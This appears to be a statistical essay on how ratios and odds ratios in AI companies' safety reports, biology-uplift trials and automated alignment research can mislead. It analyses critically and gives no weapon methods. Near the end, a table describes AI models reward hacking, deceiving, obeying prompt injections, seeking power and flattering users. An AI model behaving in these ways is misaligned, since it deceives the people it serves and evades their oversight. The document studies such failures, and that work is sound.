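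The clinicians' comparison and the real-use comparison probably don't belong in one calculation, since the clinicians rated a set of difficult conversations and the real-use figures come from ordinary traffic. In mental health conversations, the new model's failure rate was 0.61 times GPT-4o's according to clinicians, and 0.35 times August GPT-5's in real use. Dividing 0.61 by 0.35 implies that August GPT-5 failed 1.7 times as often as GPT-4o. The same calculation gives 1.4 times for self-harm and 2.9 times for emotional reliance. These ratios would mean that replacing GPT-4o with August GPT-5 made ChatGPT much worse in all three areas, which is less likely than a mismatch between the two comparisons.

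For the next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, the size and direction of the change depend on the baseline, even though the test is nominally the same. In *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI described the model, released in November, as a slight regression on mental health from the October model, though still better than August GPT-5. A month later, in its GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 Instant a mental health score of 0.883, a failure rate of 11.7%. That is 84% fewer failures than August GPT-5 but 58% more than the October model. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant failed 2.3 times as often as the October model (5.5% against 2.4%).

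These scores come from separate documents, and OpenAI may have adjusted the tests in between. "Slight" fairly describes a loss of 4 percentage points. But a reader who saw the October gain reported as a relative drop and the November loss as a slight regression couldn't easily compare them.

A model's name may not even identify a stable baseline. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5 with ChatGPT-4o in 14 scripted scenarios of 20 turns each, both in the chat app and through the developer interface. The researchers tested the developer interface twice, two months apart, and found that the models' behaviour had completely reversed. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by dating its GPT-5 baseline to 15 August, but it doesn't date the GPT-4o that the clinicians rated.

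### Do ratios or odds ratios carry over to real use?

OpenAI chose hard conversations for the test, so the August version of GPT-5 presumably failed on them far more often than in ordinary use. The relative drop on the test applies to ordinary use only if it doesn't depend on the starting failure rate.

Medical statisticians disagree about which measure is most likely to do so. Doi and colleagues proposed replacing the ratio of rates with the odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of failure by the other's. The odds of failure are the failure rate divided by the success rate, p / (1 − p). In a follow-up, *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), they argue that the odds ratio, unlike the ratio of rates, carries over between groups with different starting risks.

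The odds ratio has two mathematical advantages over the ratio of rates. Counting successes instead of failures just gives its reciprocal, and it has no upper limit. The starting rate limits how large a ratio of rates can be. If 60% of untreated patients fall ill, a treatment can multiply that rate by at most 1.67, but if 10% do, it can multiply the rate by up to 10. This limit matters little for safety fixes because it applies only to increases. A fix can cut failures by any share from 0% to 100%, whatever the starting rate.

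Xiao, Chen and colleagues, in *Is the Odds Ratio “portable” in meta-analysis?*, checked the claim against 40,243 meta-analyses, each of which pools several studies of one medical question. A portable odds ratio should be unrelated to the starting risk in each study, but they found that it tended to be lower where the starting risk was higher. Some of this would happen even with a constant true odds ratio, because a control group that has unusually many events by chance raises a study's measured starting risk and lowers its odds ratio. Xiao and colleagues recommend a model that estimates both groups' rates together.

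Critics also call the proposal circular, because it treats a mathematical property of the ratio of rates as evidence about how real treatments behave. They cite meta-analyses in which the ratio of rates is stable and the odds ratio isn't, and conclude that the stability of both measures varies by setting. This fits the penicillin example from Huitfeldt and colleagues, in which the ratio of rates is constant because of how the drug works. The critics seem right that no formula can settle in advance which measure will be stable.

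When a test mixes easy and hard prompts, the odds ratio for the whole test may also differ from the one for every kind of prompt in it, which statisticians call non-collapsibility. Suppose a model fails on 90% of hard prompts and 10% of easy ones, and a fix divides the odds of failure by 9 in both groups. The failure rates fall to 50% and 1.2%. If half the prompts are hard, the overall failure rate falls from 50% to 25.6%, which divides the overall odds by only 2.9.

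On OpenAI's automated tests, the odds of failure fell by factors of about 31 for mental health (95% interval 24 to 41), 3 for self-harm (2.3 to 3.9) and 32 for emotional reliance (22 to 47). The intervals use the same assumptions as before. Self-harm improved least by this measure as well as by relative drop, so its smaller relative drop isn't simply a result of its lower starting rate. On the mental health test, the new model failed about 9 times less often than the old one (8% against 73%), even though its odds of failure were about 31 times lower.

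OpenAI's real-use figures provide a rough check of whether either measure carried over. Columbia Public Health's *Relative Risk Regression* gives the formula for converting an odds ratio to a ratio of rates: OR / [(1 − p₀) + p₀ × OR], where OR is the new odds divided by the old, here about 1/31, and p₀ is the starting rate. That rate is unknown in real use, so the table assumes that August GPT-5 failed in 5% of the relevant conversations.

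| Topic | Relative drop on the test | Expected in real use if the odds ratio is constant | OpenAI's estimate for real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 89% | 97% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 66% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 97% | About 80% |

Both measures match the improvement in real use well enough for self-harm, but they overstate it for the other two topics, the odds ratio by more. A different starting rate wouldn't explain the odds ratio's overstatement. August GPT-5 would have had to fail in 94% of the relevant real conversations for an odds ratio of 31 to produce a 65% drop.

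### Test conversations chosen because models failed on them

OpenAI says it built the automated tests around cases its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but it can make the later improvement look larger than it is.

A chatbot's responses are partly random, so a model may fail on a prompt one time and pass the next. Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, and the old model fails on each one half the time. The developer runs each prompt once and keeps the 500 that produced a failure, so the old model's recorded failure rate on them is 100%. If the developer runs the same model on those 500 prompts again, only about 250 will fail. Failures have fallen by 50% without any change to the model. Results chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

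The developer can remove this error by discarding the responses it used to choose the prompts and running both models on those prompts again. OpenAI may well have done this. It created the mental health and emotional reliance tests after August GPT-5 came out, and writes that it ran them on that model retrospectively. If that run produced new responses, the old model's 73% failure rate on mental health doesn't contain this error.

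Even with fresh runs, a test made from one model's failures can mislead, because two models can have different weaknesses. Suppose model A always fails on the same 200 of 1,000 prompts, model B always fails on a different set of 200, and the two sets share 40 prompts. On a test made from A's 200 failures, A fails 100% of the time and B fails 20% of the time. B appears to fail 80% less often, although the two models are equally reliable on the full set. A test made from B's failures would show the opposite.

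OpenAI acknowledged this effect a year later in a different test. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models refuse prompts designed to get around their safety training. Two older models did worse than Astra, which OpenAI notes is expected because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much selection contributed to the October results. For mental health and emotional reliance, the real-use drops are smaller than the automated ones, as they would be if selection had inflated the automated drops. But the conversations and the way OpenAI found them also differ, and self-harm doesn't show the pattern. The addendum also has nine tests on other topics, such as hate and extremism, that OpenAI built in the same way. On those tests, the update's effect ranged from 58% fewer failures to 12% more, so choosing hard cases doesn't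 always produce drops of 90%. However, these tests probably predate August GPT-5, so they may not target its weaknesses.

OpenAI could rule the problem out by testing both models on conversations chosen without looking at how either had answered. A random sample of relevant real conversations would work, and so would a set written by outsiders, provided they didn't tune it against one of the models.

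The research organisation Transluce published something close to this in August 2026. It simulated over 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The relative drop ranges from 48% to 98%, depending on which models one compares. This is good evidence that newer models handle such conversations better, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the October update.

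### When graders make mistakes

OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses. Grading mistakes, even random ones, usually make a relative drop look smaller than it is.

Suppose a fix cuts the true failure rate from 20% to 2%, a relative drop of 90%. The graders catch 90% of real failures (their sensitivity) and correctly pass 95% of good responses (their specificity). They will therefore mark these shares of responses as failures:

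- before the fix, 0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%
- after the fix, 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%

The measured relative drop is 1 − 6.7/22, or about 70%.

The false alarms distort the relative drop. Missed failures alone would lower both rates by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged. But the graders wrongly fail 5% of good responses both before and after the fix, so even a perfect model would have a measured failure rate of 5%, and the measured relative drop could never exceed 77%. The absolute difference is distorted less, shrinking from 18 points to 15.3, because most of the false alarms cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other.

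An evaluator who knows the graders' accuracy can correct for their errors. The true rate is the measured rate minus the false alarm rate, divided by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The true rate after the fix is therefore (6.7% − 5%) / 0.85 = 2%. But when failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small mistakes about the graders' accuracy. If the evaluator wrongly believed the specificity to be 94% or 96%, the corrected relative drop would be 96% or 85% instead of 90%.

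Clinicians' mistakes could explain some of the gap between their figures and the others. If each clinician judged 85% of responses correctly, whether the responses were good or bad, and they erred independently, two of them would agree 74.5% of the time, which is in the middle of OpenAI's range. If the true rate of bad responses then fell from 20% to 2%, the clinicians would record a fall from 29% to 16.4%. That is a relative drop of 43%, within the published range of 39% to 52%.

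That calculation is only an illustration, because we can't tell from the agreement rate how accurate the clinicians were. Two people who each labelled 15% of responses as failures at random would also agree 74.5% of the time. OpenAI would need to publish how often clinicians judged responses undesirable, or a measure of agreement that allows for chance.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four AI graders with human experts across 70,000 ratings of mental health responses. The AI graders scored responses too generously overall, and their judgements of safety were sometimes unreliable. Generous grading mostly means missing failures, which has little effect on the ratio of failure rates if the grader misses the same share for the two models being compared.

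Tests also sometimes count acceptable responses as failures. In its 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. On a test where models rarely fail, a few such mistakes can hide most of a real improvement.

### How OpenAI's reporting has changed

OpenAI warned that its October estimates of how often these conversations occur might change substantially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement could change the numbers a lot. It also said that error rates on the hard tests didn't represent ordinary use, and that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones.

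OpenAI has since included more information about uncertainty in its technical documents. In the November 2025 addendum, it began to share results from trials in which some users received the new model before launch. It warned that these results had wide error bars, because the trials were small and failures were very rare, and it labelled several changes as having low statistical confidence. But it gave only the direction of each change, without rates or intervals. The October real-use figures came after the full launch and may be based on much more data, though OpenAI didn't say how much.

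In *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, OpenAI marked statistically significant changes on its hard single-response tests. It used an exact McNemar test, which compares two models on the same prompts using only those that one passed and the other failed. Because some older tests had become too easy, OpenAI also added mental health tests in which a simulated user reacts to the model's answers. These tests score every response in the conversation instead of only the last.

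| Failure rate in simulated conversations | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 18.2% | 2.4% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.0% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.1% | 3.7% | 8.7% |

Some of these failure rates are now so low that relative changes are nearly useless. The failure rate on emotional reliance rose from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 to 3.7% for GPT-5.5, more than sevenfold, but OpenAI reports that the change wasn't statistically significant. On mental health, the relative change can't be calculated because GPT-5.3's published failure rate rounds to zero.

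Comparisons over time remain difficult. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was measuring safety at its models' lowest reasoning settings, to reflect how most people use the models. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warned against comparing scores directly with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open test that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts and released in September. The test may soon make it easier for outsiders to run their own comparisons.

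The company's blog posts have improved less. In May, OpenAI wrote in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. For conversations spread over several chats, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI gave no rates, sample sizes or intervals, and this time it counted safe responses instead of failures. The 50% might mean 50 percentage points or a relative increase. A relative increase of 50% could take safe responses from 20% to 30%, cutting failures by an eighth, or from 60% to 90%, cutting them by three quarters.

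## Ratios from small human trials: does a model help novices in biology?

AI developers also use ratios to measure danger. Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it would help untrained people make a biological weapon. The developer compares people who can use the model with people who have only the internet. It then reports an uplift ratio, which is the mean score of the first group divided by the mean score of the second.

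Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

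| Group | Mean score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

In its threat analysis, Anthropic had set the limit for acceptable risk at a ratio of 2.8. A ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, just under the 2.8 limit, so it matters how much chance could have affected the result.

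### Three readings of "± 13%"

The card's text doesn't define the ±. It could be the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores around the mean), the standard error of the mean, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval. In a group of nine, the standard error is a third of the standard deviation, so the choice makes a large difference.

The log-ratio method from the vaccine trial also works for mean scores. If the control mean is m₀ with standard error s₀, and the mean with the model is m₁ with standard error s₁, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √((s₀/m₀)² + (s₁/m₁)²). With nine people per group, this gives:

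| Meaning of ± 13 | Standard error of each mean | 95% interval for the ratio of 2.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.3 points | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 6.6 points | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard error | 13 points | 0.8 to 7.6 |

All three intervals include 2.8, so the trial can't show that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

The widest interval is probably wrong. A standard error of 13 points would mean a standard deviation of 39 points among nine people. With a mean of 25%, that is close to the largest possible spread and would require nearly everyone to score close to 0% or 100%. Anthropic reports that every participant made critical errors, so near-perfect plans are unlikely. The other two readings imply standard deviations of 13 and 20 points, both plausible.

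Most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the control group. Its mean has the same standard error as the Opus 4 mean but is much smaller, so its relative error is two and a half times as large. If a single control participant had scored 22 points lower, the control mean would have been 22.5% instead of 25%, and the ratio would have been 2.8.

A much larger trial could have settled the question. An interval around 2.53 would end below 2.8 with about 120 people in each group if the ± is a standard deviation, or about 270 if it is the half-width of an interval.

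Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 has an interval of 1.2 to 2.5 on the first of these readings and 0.95 to 3.0 on the second. On the second reading, the trial couldn't rule out that Sonnet 4 gave no help, or that its true ratio was also above 2.8. Both models' ratios use the same control group, so an unusually weak group would have raised both.

### Fieller's method and intervals with no upper limit

The log-ratio method becomes unreliable when the control mean is small compared with its standard error. Fieller's method, used in the vaccine example to correct for treating the baseline as fixed, avoids this problem because it never divides by the control mean.

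As before, the interval consists of every ratio ρ for which m₁ − ρm₀ is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, where the standard error is √(s₁² + ρ²s₀²). Squaring this condition and collecting the terms, with z = 1.96, gives a quadratic:

(m₀² − z²s₀²)ρ² − 2m₀m₁ρ + (m₁² − z²s₁²) ≤ 0.

Suppose that 13 points is the half-width of a 95% interval, so that zs₀ and zs₁ are both 13. The quadratic becomes 456ρ² − 3150ρ + 3800 ≤ 0, which holds between its two roots, 1.6 and 5.4. The log-ratio method gave an upper limit of 4.4, so on this reading the choice of method decides whether the interval includes the fivefold threshold. If 13 points is the standard deviation, Fieller's interval is 1.8 to 3.9. (For groups this small, analysts would usually replace 1.96 with about 2.12, which raises the upper limit to 4.1.)

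The interval has two ends only if the first coefficient, m₀² − z²s₀², is positive. That requires the control mean to be more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. If 13 points is the standard error, 1.96 × 13 is 25.5, slightly more than the control mean of 25. The coefficient is then negative, and every ratio above 1.05 satisfies the inequality, however large. (Some large negative ratios do too, but scores can't be negative.)

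This answer is sensible because if the true control mean could be almost zero, the true ratio could be arbitrarily large. The log-ratio method's upper limit of 7.6 depends on the assumption that the error in the logarithm of the control mean follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when the standard error is half the mean.

Before calculating a ratio, an evaluator can check whether the 95% interval for the control group's mean includes zero. If it does, the data put no upper limit on the uplift ratio, and the evaluator should report the difference in scores instead. Here that difference is 38 points, with a 95% interval of 26 to 50 points if the ± is a standard deviation and 20 to 56 if it is a half-width.

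### How the control group caps the ratio

Anthropic's upper threshold, a fivefold ratio, was impossible to reach in this trial. The controls averaged 25% and nobody can score more than 100%, so the ratio would have been 4 even if every participant with Opus 4 had written a perfect plan. A ratio of 5 is possible only when the controls average 20% or less.

Because scores have a ceiling, even a very helpful model can't produce a large ratio when controls do well. A trivial gain can produce one if controls score close to zero. For example, a rise from 1% to 5% is a fivefold uplift, but the resulting plan is still nearly worthless. It helps to report the gain in percentage points alongside the ratio, since this distinguishes the two cases.

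But Anthropic set the raw gain too high to help. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two mean scores, the largest possible gain from 25% is 75 points, so the threshold of 80 was also out of reach. In fact, the second condition could never add anything to the first. A gain of 80 points requires controls at 20% or below, and from there it always gives a ratio of at least 5. A threshold of 50 points would have been more useful, because it would catch a rise from 40% to 90%, which is a ratio of only 2.25. (If "raw uplift" instead means the score of the group with the model, 80% was attainable.)

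The ratio also depends on where zero falls on the rubric. Suppose 10 of the 100 points were for easy steps that everyone got right. Removing them would lower the two means to 15 and 53 points and raise the ratio from 2.5 to 3.5, even though the model helped just as much and the difference was still 38 points. Anthropic faced a changed rubric when it compared the new models with Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose ratio was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated version. Thresholds such as 2.8 and 5 therefore apply only to a particular rubric and to controls of similar ability.

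*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an earlier pilot, from 2024, in which eight people did basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no evidence of uplift, but the controls did surprisingly well on every task, which left little room for improvement. If controls succeed 90% of the time, the ratio of success rates can't exceed 1.11.

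### Decisions near a threshold

Opus 4's result was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic judged it close enough that it couldn't rule out the need for AI Safety Level 3, its stricter set of security measures and safeguards against misuse. Anthropic also considered other evidence, including concerns from biosecurity experts who had questioned the model at length. It released Opus 4 at Level 3 as a precaution and Sonnet 4 at the lower Level 2.

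This was the right way to treat an estimate so close to the threshold. To show that a model is safe, a developer should check whether the whole interval lies below the threshold, since the estimate alone could fall there by chance. Anthropic didn't publish such an interval, but its decision was consistent with using one. The drawback of this approach is that small trials will trigger precautions for some harmless models. Anthropic also warned that written plans are a much weaker test than real attempts, which require materials, persistence and practical skill.

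The same difficulty came up six months later in a trial described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. People with PhD-level expertise wrote a virology protocol. Before the trial, the company registered two important signals of growing capability: a mean uplift above 2, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 in the group with the model. The uplift was 1.97, and the average was 5.8 critical failures.

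| Model | Mean score with the model | Uplift ratio | Implied control mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The ratio would have reached 2 if the mean score had been 0.678 instead of 0.668. No trial of ordinary size can measure a difference that small, and the written results include no margin of error.

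The baseline had also changed. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the controls scored higher in the later one. Anthropic sensibly divided each model's score by that of its own control group, but a higher control mean reduces the highest possible ratio, which fell from about 3.6 to 2.9. Between the two trials the ratio rose by only 8%, while the gain in score rose by nearly half. Anthropic called Opus 4.5 meaningfully more helpful than earlier models and said that ruling out the next danger level was less clear than it would like.

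In the summary of its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic calls the uplift "limited" for people who otherwise couldn't develop biological weapons, and is less certain about people who already have expertise. Stating the conclusion in words avoids a false contrast between ratios of 1.97 and 2.00, but readers still need both groups' scores and their margins of error to judge what "limited" means.

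### The Active Site trial: 153 people, nine successes

A much larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4. Participants attempted five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the success criteria.

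The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing all three of the tasks they considered core. In the group with LLMs 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79. The log-ratio method gives

SE = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65,

and a 95% interval from 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used the Koopman method, which performs better with small counts, and got 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have reduced the chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by two and a half.

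The result gives no sign that the models helped, but it can't rule out a large benefit. The P value of 0.759 comes from a one-sided Fisher's exact test. It means that if chance alone had divided the nine successes between the groups, the LLM group, which had four, would have had four or more 76% of the time. A P value this high is easy to misread as evidence that the models didn't help.

Nine successes are too few for a precise ratio, even with 153 participants. One more success in the LLM group would have made the ratio 0.99, and two more would have made it 1.18. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

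The researchers had expected many more successes. They chose the sample size by assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Single tasks had more successes. The counts below follow from the published percentages and ratios:

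| Task | With LLMs (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 8 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

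The best evidence of uplift is in cell culture, where the LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner. The P value for the difference in success rates was 0.059 among everyone randomised and 0.025 among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because leaving people out after randomisation can make the groups less comparable, and because the researchers compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

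The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than a lead in 21 of 22 separate experiments. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so one early advantage shows up repeatedly in the count.

### Pooling the tasks in a Bayesian model

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks. Their main estimate is that LLMs multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1.

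In outline, the model gives each participant a log-odds of success on each task, which is the sum of three parts:

- how easy the task is,
- how skilled the participant is, and
- the effect of having LLMs on that task, for people in the LLM group.

The statistical model treats the five LLM effects as draws from one common distribution and estimates its average and spread from the data. The more alike the effects look, the more strongly the model pulls each estimate away from its own task's data and towards the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It helps most for tasks with few successes, because it also uses data from the other tasks to estimate their effects.

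For the three core tasks together, the statistical model's ratio is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This interval is half as wide as the raw one on the logarithmic scale. An ordinary analysis would need about four times as many participants to get the same precision. The model is more precise because it uses 279 successes on single tasks instead of nine completions of all three. Its estimate is above 1, while the raw ratio was below 1, because the LLM group did better on four of the five tasks.

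The model needs the skill term because someone who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at another. Without it, the model would treat five results from one person as if they came from five people, and its interval would be too narrow. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks, as if they were independent, predicts that 1.9% of the LLM group and 1.2% of the internet group would complete all three. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, partly because of these differences in skill and partly because participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

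The pooled estimate depends on several assumptions, the most important being that the LLM effects on different tasks are related, so that success in cell culture is evidence about cloning. This may not hold, because participants got usable instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the LLMs often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. The data are not enough to decide, since a version of the model without pooling across tasks predicted held-out results almost as well (a score of −310.8 against −309.0, where higher is better). It is also hard to estimate from five tasks how much LLM effects vary, so the prior assumptions about that spread probably influence the result somewhat.

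The figure of 1.42 is a prediction for new participants on a hypothetical sixth task, so it applies only if that task resembles the five in the trial. The ratio also depends on how hard the task is. In micropipetting, 78% of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.29.

Hong and colleagues label the analysis post hoc and found similar pooled estimates with other versions of the statistical model. It is reasonable to conclude that a modest benefit is more likely than none, and that a very large one is unlikely. But Hong and colleagues go a little too far when they offer the upper limit of 2.62 as a bound for policy discussions, because that limit holds only if the model is right. The raw data for the core tasks happen to give the same upper limit, with far less certainty at the lower end.

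In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the authors argues that the trial's lasting value is a measured baseline for novices, which experts had disagreed about. The post gives a possible future uplift as 15 percentage points instead of as a ratio. That makes sense with such a low baseline, because adding 15 points to 6.6% would give a ratio of 3.3, while adding them to the 55% who managed cell culture alone would give only 1.27.

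### A different outcome gives a different ratio

Novices seem to gain far more from LLMs on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. It reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

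The 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues label its interval as one for an odds ratio, and they put adjusted accuracy at about 5% without LLMs and just over 17% with them. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy from 5% to 18%, close to the reported figure. The ratio of the two reported accuracies is about 3.5, and converting the interval to a ratio of accuracies, with the baseline fixed at 5%, gives a range of about 2.4 to 5.3. The benefit is still large, but "4.16 times more accurate" overstates it. The overstatement would be much worse with a higher baseline. At 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy only to 81%, or 1.6 times the baseline.

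The three trials measured different things:

| Trial | Outcome | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Mean score for a written plan | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | 1.8 to 3.6, or 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Share completing three laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer-based problems | About 5% | Over 17% | About 3.5 | 2.4 to 5.3 |

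The laboratory result doesn't necessarily contradict the other two, because its wide interval includes Anthropic's 2.53 and the lower end of Zhang and colleagues' range. Still, there is good reason to expect a real difference, since an LLM can write much of a plan or answer a question outright but can't do a novice's laboratory work. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM.

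Scoring rules also affect the ratio. On three of Zhang and colleagues' tests, participants had to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones to get any credit. Such strict marking keeps the control score low, which leaves room for a large ratio. Anthropic's rubric gave credit for partial progress, so its controls reached 25% and its ratio could not go above 4.

Even within Zhang and colleagues' study, the ratio varied widely:

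| Test | Internet only | With LLMs | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 23 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31 points | 4.0 |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −5 points | 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues single out the fourfold increase on the pathogen test as the most extreme case. But the ratio is larger on the virology test, and the gain in points is larger on the coding task.

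Ten people produced all the answers for six of the eight problem sets, so the number of answers makes the study look larger than it is.

Long-Form Virology was the one test where LLMs didn't help. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed most of the advantage of having an LLM, because nobody had to find the key source. An uplift ratio depends on what the control group can use, and here a single document may have been enough to lower it to about 1.

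## Share of the gap closed: Anthropic's automated researchers

An uplift ratio depends heavily on how well the control group does, and it has no fixed maximum. Dividing a gain by the largest gain available gives a score that is easier to read, because 0 means no progress and 1 means the full gain was achieved. Two 2026 studies from Anthropic and its fellowship programme use such scores to judge whether AI agents can do safety research by themselves.

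*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) describes agents that tried to train unwanted behaviour out of small open models. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then saw its own and its teammates' scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours or until scores stopped rising.

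Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the headroom closed, or relative drop in failures: (result − baseline) / (1 − baseline), where the baseline is the untrained model's score. A geometric mean combined these scores into one figure. Chen and colleagues then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke the behaviour and a judge model rates the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10.

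| Behaviour | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Headroom closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 152 | 67% |
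| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
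| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

The table doesn't show which behaviours are easiest to fix, because the rows have different benchmarks and starting rates, and often different models.

### How noise grows as headroom shrinks

The ten figures are reported without confidence intervals. The benchmarks average about 200 test items, with a minimum of 25. The table below uses the log-ratio method to show what tests of this size can establish when a technique halves the number of failures.

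| Items | Failures before and after | Headroom closed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 to 50 | 50% | 34% to 62% |
| 200 | 20 to 10 | 50% | −4% to 76% |
| 200 | 10 to 5 | 50% | −44% to 83% |
| 25 | 12 to 6 | 50% | −12% to 78% |

If the baseline model failed only 10 times, a single extra right answer closes 10% of the headroom.

Chen and colleagues limited this problem by using only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 0.9, so it failed more than 20 items on a 200-item test. The real intervals are probably somewhat narrower than these, because both versions of a model answered the same items.

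They picked the qualifying model with the most room to improve. This is sensible, but it allows some regression to the mean. If a model's true failure rate is 50% and an unlucky first test puts it at 54%, retesting the unchanged model would appear to close 7% of the headroom.

### Combining benchmarks with a geometric mean

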